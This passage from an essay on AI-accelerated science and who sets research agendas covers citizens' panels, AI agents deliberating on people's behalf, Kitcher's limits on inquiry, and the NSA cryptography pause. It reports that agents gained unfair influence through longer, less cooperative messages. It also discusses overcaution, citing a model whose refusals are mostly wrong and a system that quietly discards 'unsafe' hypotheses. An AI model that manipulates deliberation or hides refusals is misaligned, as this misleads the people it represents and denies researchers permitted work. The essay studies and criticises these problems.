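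Mathematics has sped up the most. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups on 6 October. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

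The 4,000 attempts are a better measure of the number of agenda choices than the 722 papers, but even that figure may be too high. Mathematicians had posed many of the problems long before, and OpenAI may have made only one real decision, to try a long list of them. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), an independent group of mathematicians asks AI companies to explain how they chose their problems and to report how many others of similar difficulty their models failed to solve.

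The same group shows that people can deliberate quickly about a single urgent question. OpenAI announced on 21 September that it was working with the group, and eight days later the group published recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and OpenAI refused. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* makes clear that the group has no power over any company's decisions, so more time for discussion would hardly have changed OpenAI's response.

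### One panel and 4,800 questions

Suppose a citizens' panel can weigh 40 items a year, slightly more than the JLA's average in its first decade, and an AI system proposes 400 research questions a month, or 4,800 a year. The panel could consider only about 0.8 percent of them one at a time. To cover them all, it would have to weigh them in batches of 120, treating each batch as one item.

Real exercises use batches too. The Australian partnership merged about 12 questions into each of its 49 questions, and the Dutch agenda merged about 84 into each of its 140. But the panel can give only one answer per batch. Suppose it would approve 30 of the 120 questions in a batch if it could look at each. If it approves the batch, 90 questions it doesn't want go ahead, and if it rejects the batch, it loses the 30 it wanted.

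How the questions are grouped can decide which ones get approved. Suppose a panel reviews 480 questions in four batches of 120, wants 120 of them, and approves a batch only if it wants most of the questions in it. If the wanted questions are spread evenly, 30 to a batch, the panel will reject all four batches. If they are all in one batch, it will approve that batch and get exactly what it wanted. But to group them that way, somebody would have to know in advance which questions the panel wants.

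Unusual questions are especially likely to be lost when questions are batched and summarised. A question about the mould in Fleming's spoiled dish would have belonged in a batch about how bacterial colonies vary, and a summary of that batch probably wouldn't have mentioned it.

Batching does much less harm when all the questions in a batch matter for the same reason. If all 120 are steps towards a malaria vaccine, and the panel has said how much it wants one, a competent system can rank the steps without asking again. AI increases the number of steps much faster than the number of things people want, so the panel may have far fewer than 4,800 decisions to make itself. Still, some questions will produce surprising results or raise trade-offs that nobody has discussed. If only 2 percent do, the panel will face 96 a year, more than twice as many as it can handle.

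### Does cheap testing make choosing less important?

Charles Peirce thought researchers should choose hypotheses largely by the resources needed to test them. In a passage that Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao quote in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026), he wrote that proposed hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes so much time, energy and money that economy outweighs everything else. An unlikely hypothesis may therefore deserve to be tested first if testing it takes few resources. For $100,000, a laboratory could test one hypothesis with a 50 percent chance of being right, or a hundred $1,000 hypotheses that each have a 5 percent chance. It could expect about five of the hundred to be right.

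If AI made all testing nearly free, researchers could test everything and would have little need to choose beforehand. OpenAI's work in mathematics comes close to this. When an attempt takes a few hours of computing, researchers have little reason to hold a meeting about whether to make it.

A computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean, but mathematicians have limited attention and must still choose afterwards which of the 372 groups of papers to spend months understanding. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research.

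Most other research depends on something that AI doesn't make easier to get. Ting and colleagues point out that astronomers are mainly short of observations, which require new instruments and surveys. In medicine, the limit may be the number of patients. De Silva and colleagues report that nearly 1,280 Australian children and adolescents received a cancer diagnosis in 2024. If a trial needs 200 of them and each patient can join only one, Australia can fill six trials a year, however many treatments an AI system proposes.

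Under such a limit, choosing well matters more when ideas are easier to produce. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments a year and one proposal in 100 is excellent. With 40 proposals, a laboratory with perfect judgment would run an average of 0.4 excellent experiments, only 0.2 more than if it chose at random. With 4,000 proposals, it could fill all 20 places with excellent experiments, while choosing at random would still yield an average of 0.2.

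Researchers may start to choose projects differently without noticing. Ting and colleagues observe that the criteria for what is worth pursuing are often unwritten, and they worry that these criteria will drift towards what AI makes easy without anyone deciding they should.

### Rationing deliberation

A panel could make only the large choices, such as how to divide money among diseases, and leave routine ones to researchers or AI, as Heidari and Mohseni would allow. Large choices also stay relevant for longer. De Silva and colleagues finished checking the literature in March 2025 and published their list in May 2026. Somebody might have answered one of the ten questions in those 14 months, but families' reasons for wanting answers would hardly have changed. The organisers could cross off an answered question without holding another workshop.

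Fast deliberation tends to stay general, however. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met for two days and agreed on seven main recommendations, published in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). The mathematicians want people to shape the direction of mathematics, but their recommendations cover matters such as training, credit and shared resources, not which problems should come first.

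If people agree on standing criteria, a single deliberation can govern thousands of later choices. De Silva and colleagues, for example, ranked the questions separately for patients and survivors, caregivers, and professionals, and gave each group equal weight. Without this rule, the 289 caregivers in the second survey would have had about nine times the weight of the 32 patients and survivors. An AI system could apply such a rule to every new question without another discussion. It would need instructions to stop and ask when a question involves a trade-off that the criteria don't cover.

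The panel could also check a random sample of the system's decisions, much as a funder might sample the proposals left off a shortlist. If the panel uses half of its 40 items for this, and 5 percent of the system's decisions go against its wishes, it has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1 percent do, the chance falls to 18 percent. Random audits are therefore good at exposing a system that often goes wrong, but they can easily miss a rare disaster. The panel would do better to review every expensive or irreversible project and sample the rest.

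Companies can give people more time by releasing results slowly. In late October, OpenAI announced three more discoveries and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as a kind of raw research data that people still have to turn into understanding. The company published the mathematics at once, arranged for an outside group to interpret the computer science, and withheld the physics until outside experts could decide how to release it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026). Many researchers were tired of the stream of AI results and asked why OpenAI should pick the experts.

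Releasing results more slowly can't change which questions the model worked on. To leave time for deliberation about that choice, a company would have to wait before starting the research. Waiting a year might do little harm in pure mathematics, where many of the problems had been open for decades, but people could die if the search for a cancer drug were delayed that long.

### AI stand-ins for citizens

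People could send AI agents to deliberate for them, rather than slow research down. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews a person about an issue, then represents them in a discussion with other agents. A neutral agent drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety, and rated each out of 10:

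- Joining a discussion with four AI agents: 7.6
- Sending an agent to the discussion: 6.9
- Giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone: 6.1

Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single system and taking part directly, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent comes from a separate questionnaire, but on the ratings out of 10, agents closed only a little over half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points).

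The experiment doesn't show how agents compare with a citizens' panel, because nobody in it deliberated with other people. When asked to imagine the comparison, participants split evenly between agents and a discussion among people. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but a group of people might still have reached a different decision.

Participants' preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent had represented them and 15.4 after they had taken part directly. Some of this may just be people answering differently the second time. But if the changes were real, the agents had argued for views that the people they represented no longer held. Kitcher's deliberators vote on their tutored preferences, so a process closer to his ideal would let people correct their agents and then run the discussion again.

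In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers moved the final budget further towards their side. Speaking later also helped, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four other models. Someone who knew this could get more than a fair share, and 80 percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Organisers could reduce the problem by limiting message length, randomising the speaking order and giving everyone the same model.

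Agents may also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, every group agreed by the earliest round at which discussion could end. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because budgets force a choice between priorities. If agents representing patients and astronomers settled their differences this quickly, they might hide a conflict that the people themselves would want to debate.

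Many people may not want to take part in deliberations that AI helps run. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as checking facts or summarising arguments, with three assigned to people and three to AI. Respondents were less interested in joining when AI did the task, and expected the deliberation to be worse. Those who saw AI as risky were the most put off. Respondents were reacting to short descriptions of AI as an organiser, so they might feel differently after trying it or having an AI agent of their own.

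If people who distrust AI stay away, those who remain will probably be too favourable to it. This bias would matter a great deal on a panel that decides how far to rely on AI in research. The participants in the experiment with agents had all agreed to join an online study, and those who used AI more or had a higher opinion of it were more satisfied with all three methods.

Organisers could offer a discussion run by people to anyone who prefers one, and use agents mainly to sort the questions. The agents could go through all 4,800 questions and send the panel the 40 on which they disagree most. But the panel would then never see conflicts that the agents had settled too easily, so it should pick some of its 40 at random.

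## Which lines of research should be declined, and who should decide?

Setting a research agenda also means deciding what nobody should study. Most people agree that researchers shouldn't abuse their subjects, however interesting the results would be. It is harder to decide about research that harms nobody while it is being done but whose results could.

### Kitcher's argument about free inquiry

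Kitcher starts from a quarrel in the 1970s, when critics accused the biologist E. O. Wilson of using evolutionary theory to give unwarranted support to the view that sex roles and inequality are inevitable. Wilson denied drawing many of these conclusions and accused the critics of threatening free inquiry. Kitcher asks why free inquiry should outweigh other concerns. He published his argument in the journal *Noûs* in 1997 and reworked it for his 2001 book.

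He imagines a society in which the members of one group have worse lives than other people, partly because it was once widely believed that they were naturally unsuited to certain roles. Few people still defend this belief in public, but traces of it remain. Scientists now propose to find out whether it is true. Kitcher argues that they should not do so if five conditions hold:

1. If people take the results to support the old belief, it will partly revive. If they take the results to refute it, what remains of it will hardly weaken.
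2. If the belief revives, the group's lives will get worse, for instance because governments cut programmes that help its members. Otherwise their lives will stay much the same.
3. People tend to think that the evidence for the belief is stronger than it is.
4. The results will probably be indecisive, so a careful judge would give the belief about a 50 percent chance of being true.
5. Most people will treat such results as near proof of the belief.

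Kitcher gives no figures for the harm, but invented ones can illustrate his argument. Suppose a revival of the belief would lower the group's well-being by 100 units, a refutation would raise it by 5, and there is an 80 percent chance that people will read the results as support for the belief. The expected effect on the group is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 5 = −79. A refutation would have to raise the group's well-being by 400 units for the expected effect to be zero.

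Kitcher adds the moral premise that people should not do what can be expected to make the worst off even worse off. If the conditions hold, scientists therefore have a duty not to investigate the question. He suspects that some research on differences between races and sexes meets these conditions. Since the nineteenth century, when scientists measured skulls, people have repeatedly accepted a new supposed proof of natural inequality until somebody painstakingly exposed its flaws. This history supports the last three conditions, but Kitcher admits that establishing the first two would require detailed sociological work.

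### A duty without a ban

It doesn't follow that governments should forbid the research, and Kitcher thinks a ban would make matters worse. People who half believe in natural inequality would conclude that officials were hiding an unpleasant truth, and the banned researchers could pose as heirs of Galileo. He expects much the same reaction if governments only withdrew public funding.

Some critics describe Kitcher as going further. *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* presents him as wanting such research "prohibited", a position his 2001 chapter expressly rejects. Mercer, in *Why Scholars Won’t Research Group Differences*, reads the 1997 article and the 2011 book as saying that universities should actively discourage it, though in 2001 Kitcher doubted that official discouragement would work. An abstract reposted by the blogger timallenmdjd (2013) describes him as still opposing formal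 limits in 2011, because they would aggravate the underlying social problems.

Kitcher doesn't expect much from individual conscience either. The researchers most attracted to the subject are likely to share the bias, or to believe their new method has overcome it, so they will sincerely deny that the conditions apply to them. The duty therefore has the least effect on the people it was meant for, though it could still influence others, such as a student choosing a supervisor or a colleague asked to collaborate.

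### Mill and other replies

Wilson's defence draws on a tradition that goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill gave four reasons for letting people argue freely. An opinion we feel sure of may be false, a false opinion may contain some truth, and even a true opinion can become a prejudice or lose its meaning if nobody challenges it.

Kitcher replies that Mill valued open debate because it helps people decide how to live, and that freedom for Mill meant "pursuing our own good in our own way". If research leads others to treat a group as inferior, the group's members may lose some of this freedom. In *Two Millian Arguments*, Eigi (2012) therefore describes Kitcher's case as a Millian argument against unrestricted inquiry.

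Kitcher argues that the same reasoning would not have stopped Galileo and Darwin, even though their discoveries upset many people. They opposed what almost everyone believed, so the public was biased against their conclusions. A scientist who announces natural differences between races may be contradicting most academics, but many people outside universities, some of them powerful, are ready to believe the claim. Kitcher also denies that one exception would destroy the general practice of free inquiry, provided that scientists abandon research only when it is clearly harmful.

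*Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* argues that key premises of Kitcher's argument are unconvincing. The first condition seems the most doubtful, because it assumes that refuting the belief does little good. Kitcher says that the flawed studies lost their standing only because somebody examined them closely, which often meant doing more research on the same question. If some scientists ignore the duty, others may have good reason to study the subject in order to answer them. His argument is a better reason not to open a new line of research than to leave an existing one unchallenged.

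*Science, Biases, and the Threat of Global Pessimism* proposes a different remedy for bias, which is to include people with diverse interests and assumptions in the scientific community. This should help scientists catch one another's mistakes. But the fifth condition concerns the public, and a diverse team could still publish a careful, inconclusive paper that newspapers report as proof. Aikin and Talisse, who also find Kitcher's proposal inadequate, suggest norms for communicating controversial findings. These norms address the right problem, though researchers can't control what others make of their work.

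If every scientist in a field declined to study a question, outsiders might wrongly conclude, as they might from a ban, that everybody knows the answer and nobody dares to publish it. Scientists could explain that they declined because the evidence would be indecisive and people would read too much into it, but Kitcher concedes that even this explanation may do harm.

### When the harm doesn't depend on prejudice

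Some knowledge would be dangerous even in a society without prejudice. Kitcher imagines discovering that broccoli, bananas and bluefish, cooked in the right proportions, explode with more force than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. People who normally defend all research might still agree that nobody should look for the recipe.

The conditions about bias don't apply here, because the recipe would work whatever people believed about it. The duty to protect people from foreseeable harm still applies, and more directly, because the harm comes from the result being true rather than from people misreading it.

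Kitcher's assumption that the research has almost no benefit for those at risk is less likely to hold here. A locksmith who finds a flaw in a common lock has learned how to burgle houses, but she can also tell people to change their locks. Someone has to weigh the benefit against the risk in each case, and the answer may depend on how quickly people can change their locks.

His case against a ban is also weaker here. Banning research on race and intelligence may strengthen the belief that does the harm, but banning a recipe doesn't make it more dangerous. Voluntary restraint is also less reliable, because a single publication may be enough to cause the harm. If ten laboratories each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish a recipe, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

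Kitcher's rule of giving up research only when it is clearly harmful is hard to apply to unlikely disasters. Suppose a project would save 100 lives but might lead to an attack that kills a million people. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 lives and the project should stop. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 10 lives and the project should go ahead. Nobody can estimate such small chances well, so the decision depends largely on whether supporters must show that the project is safe enough or opponents must show that it is too dangerous.

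### When the model refuses

An AI research system can decline a request itself, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with one of the eight problems in TasteVal. A model can also help with most of a vaccine project and refuse only the step that would also help someone make a disease more dangerous.

But the model usually has only the information the user gives it. It can't check whether she works in a secure laboratory, and someone with bad intentions can lie or divide a dangerous task into parts that look harmless. It is also likely to repeat its mistakes. If one scientist refuses to join a project, another may agree, but copies of a single model will tend to refuse the same researchers for the same reasons.

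The model's developer has usually trained it to refuse certain requests, so a refusal partly reflects the developer's decision about acceptable risk. The researcher can argue with the model, but the people who would suffer if it helped the wrong person aren't present. They have a say only if the developer consulted them or a law reflects their interests.

### When the developer removes the ability

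In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI limited the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, instead of relying on the model to refuse hacking requests. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company announced the limits when it introduced the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That was still well above the previous model's 33 percent.

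Moonshot had good reason to act during training, because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Teaching the model something it never learned takes more work, though a determined group with suitable data might manage it.

The limits had a modest effect. They reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. The model fails twice as often as it would have without them, but it still succeeds at about four tasks in five. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing the ability unusually frank for a product launch, and points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

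Removing an ability from a model affects every user. A hospital's security team may want to attack its own network to find the weak points before criminals do, and the model is now worse at this too. The team can't ask Moonshot for an exception, because the published weights are the same for everybody. The people hackers might attack also had no evident way to ask for stricter limits.

A company that keeps its weights private can give some users abilities that it withholds from others. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. This lets some defenders use those abilities, but the company chooses whom to trust. A large bank would probably get access more easily than a small clinic with no contacts at OpenAI.

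### The dispute over cryptography

Public bodies can limit research by all companies at once. In late 2026, the American government tried to do this with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and passwords secret.

Companies had been publishing some of their findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two algorithms, though the attacks did not threaten any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such attacks. The world was replacing older encryption with post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and AI could test the replacements before everybody depended on them.

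Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) later announced, on 5 December, that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and promised more safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

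The companies did not mention a pause, but news outlets did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Unnamed sources told Reuters that both companies and Google had paused (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, thought it unclear whether all three had.

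The Reuters sources added that the NSA was considering lasting rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the agency might see significant findings first, and companies might have to limit what their customers could do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments rarely require clearances for theoretical science. In the 1990s, the American government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

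### Disclosure and discovery

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems people use, and should give others time to fix them. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because people trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it, and no one can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement.

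Her distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove the risk, because an unpublished discovery can still be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work.

Whether looking for weaknesses makes people safer depends largely on whether an enemy would find them anyway. Suppose replacing the old encryption takes three years, and a hostile state has a 50 percent chance of finding a weakness on its own two years from now. If companies don't look for the weakness, systems will be exposed for an expected 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 years, even if defenders notice the state's discovery at once.

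Now suppose the companies find the weakness today and warn everyone, with a 20 percent chance that the state steals the discovery immediately. Theft would expose systems for the full three years. If there is no theft, the state still has a 50 percent chance of finding the weakness itself in two years, when replacing the systems would take one more year. The expected exposure is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 year, so looking is better. But if the state had only a 10 percent chance of finding the weakness itself, looking would raise the expected exposure from 0.3 to about 0.7 years.

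By December the companies had found the weaknesses and the NSA had told people to change their encryption. Turning the findings into better attacks on the old systems would improve safety less than the first warning did, and it would give thieves more to steal. Testing the replacements is still valuable because the world is about to depend on them. A pause limited to research on the old systems would be easier to justify than one on all cryptography research.

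### Who had a say?

Almost everyone who uses the internet had a stake in this decision, including billions of people outside the United States. But VandeHei describes months of secret conversations between the government and a few companies. The NSA also scrutinizes unreleased models more widely, and the administration has rejected or pulled back some of them. VandeHei compares this wider scrutiny to a "secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the government should decide who sees such work.

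An elected government has a better claim to decide than a company, since voters can eventually remove it. But voters can't judge a policy they don't know about, and foreigners can't vote at all. The NSA also breaks codes as part of its work, so a rule giving it the first look at new weaknesses might tempt it to keep some for its own use. In this case it warned the public, and did so sooner than the companies had expected.

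Kitcher's ideal deliberation offers limited help with these questions. Reviewing the 2001 book in Issues in Science and Technology, Jamieson remarks that Kitcher says little about how the deliberators would set moral limits on research. On Brown's reading, Kitcher could even accept a secret decision by officials if it came close to what the deliberators would have chosen.

The rules for handling a weakness can be public even if the weakness is secret. Without learning how to attack anything, a citizens' panel could decide how much risk justifies a pause, how long a pause may last without review, and whether an agency that breaks codes should supervise the pause. People from other countries could take part too. Officials could then apply the rules to secret findings, and independent inspectors with security clearances could check whether they had done so.

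### Wrong refusals and appeals

Any system that stops dangerous research will also stop some harmless research. Suppose a model receives 10,000 research requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and refuses 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 2 percent of the rest. It will refuse 9 dangerous requests and about 200 harmless ones, so about 96 percent of its refusals will be wrong. This policy may still be worthwhile if the 9 dangerous requests could have led to disasters, but not if the worst of them would have caused only minor harm.

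Wrong refusals are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people harmed when research doesn't happen. These refusals may also do the most harm to patients with diseases that already receive too little research, because scientists who study dangerous infections need to ask about topics that a cautious model avoids.

Open refusals are better than hidden ones because researchers can respond to them. If a system quietly gives a weaker answer or leaves a hypothesis off its list, a scientist may conclude that the idea was bad. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, discards hypotheses that look unsafe at the same stage as those that look flawed. A system should tell the user when it has withheld something for safety, even if it can't say exactly what.

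An appeal should then go to a person. If the model decided appeals, anyone who could invent a convincing story would win. The researcher could give her name, institution, purpose and safety arrangements, and a specialist who did not write the original rule would check them. At half an hour each, reviewing all 209 refusals in the example would take about 105 hours, so a company could promise an answer within days. The specialist could also approve part of the project, or allow it only in a secure laboratory.

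The developer should publish how many refusals its reviewers overturn, and in which fields. If reviewers overturned most refusals about one disease, the developer would know that the rule behind them needed changing. An independent body should hear the most serious cases, because a company has a reason to refuse too much when it fears bad publicity and too little when it is losing customers.

Appeals of this kind correct only mistaken refusals, which researchers know about and can contest. People living near a laboratory don't know when a system has agreed to help with research there, so they can't appeal. To give them a comparable right, the independent body would also have to review a sample of approvals, publish what it safely could, and include people who would bear the risk.
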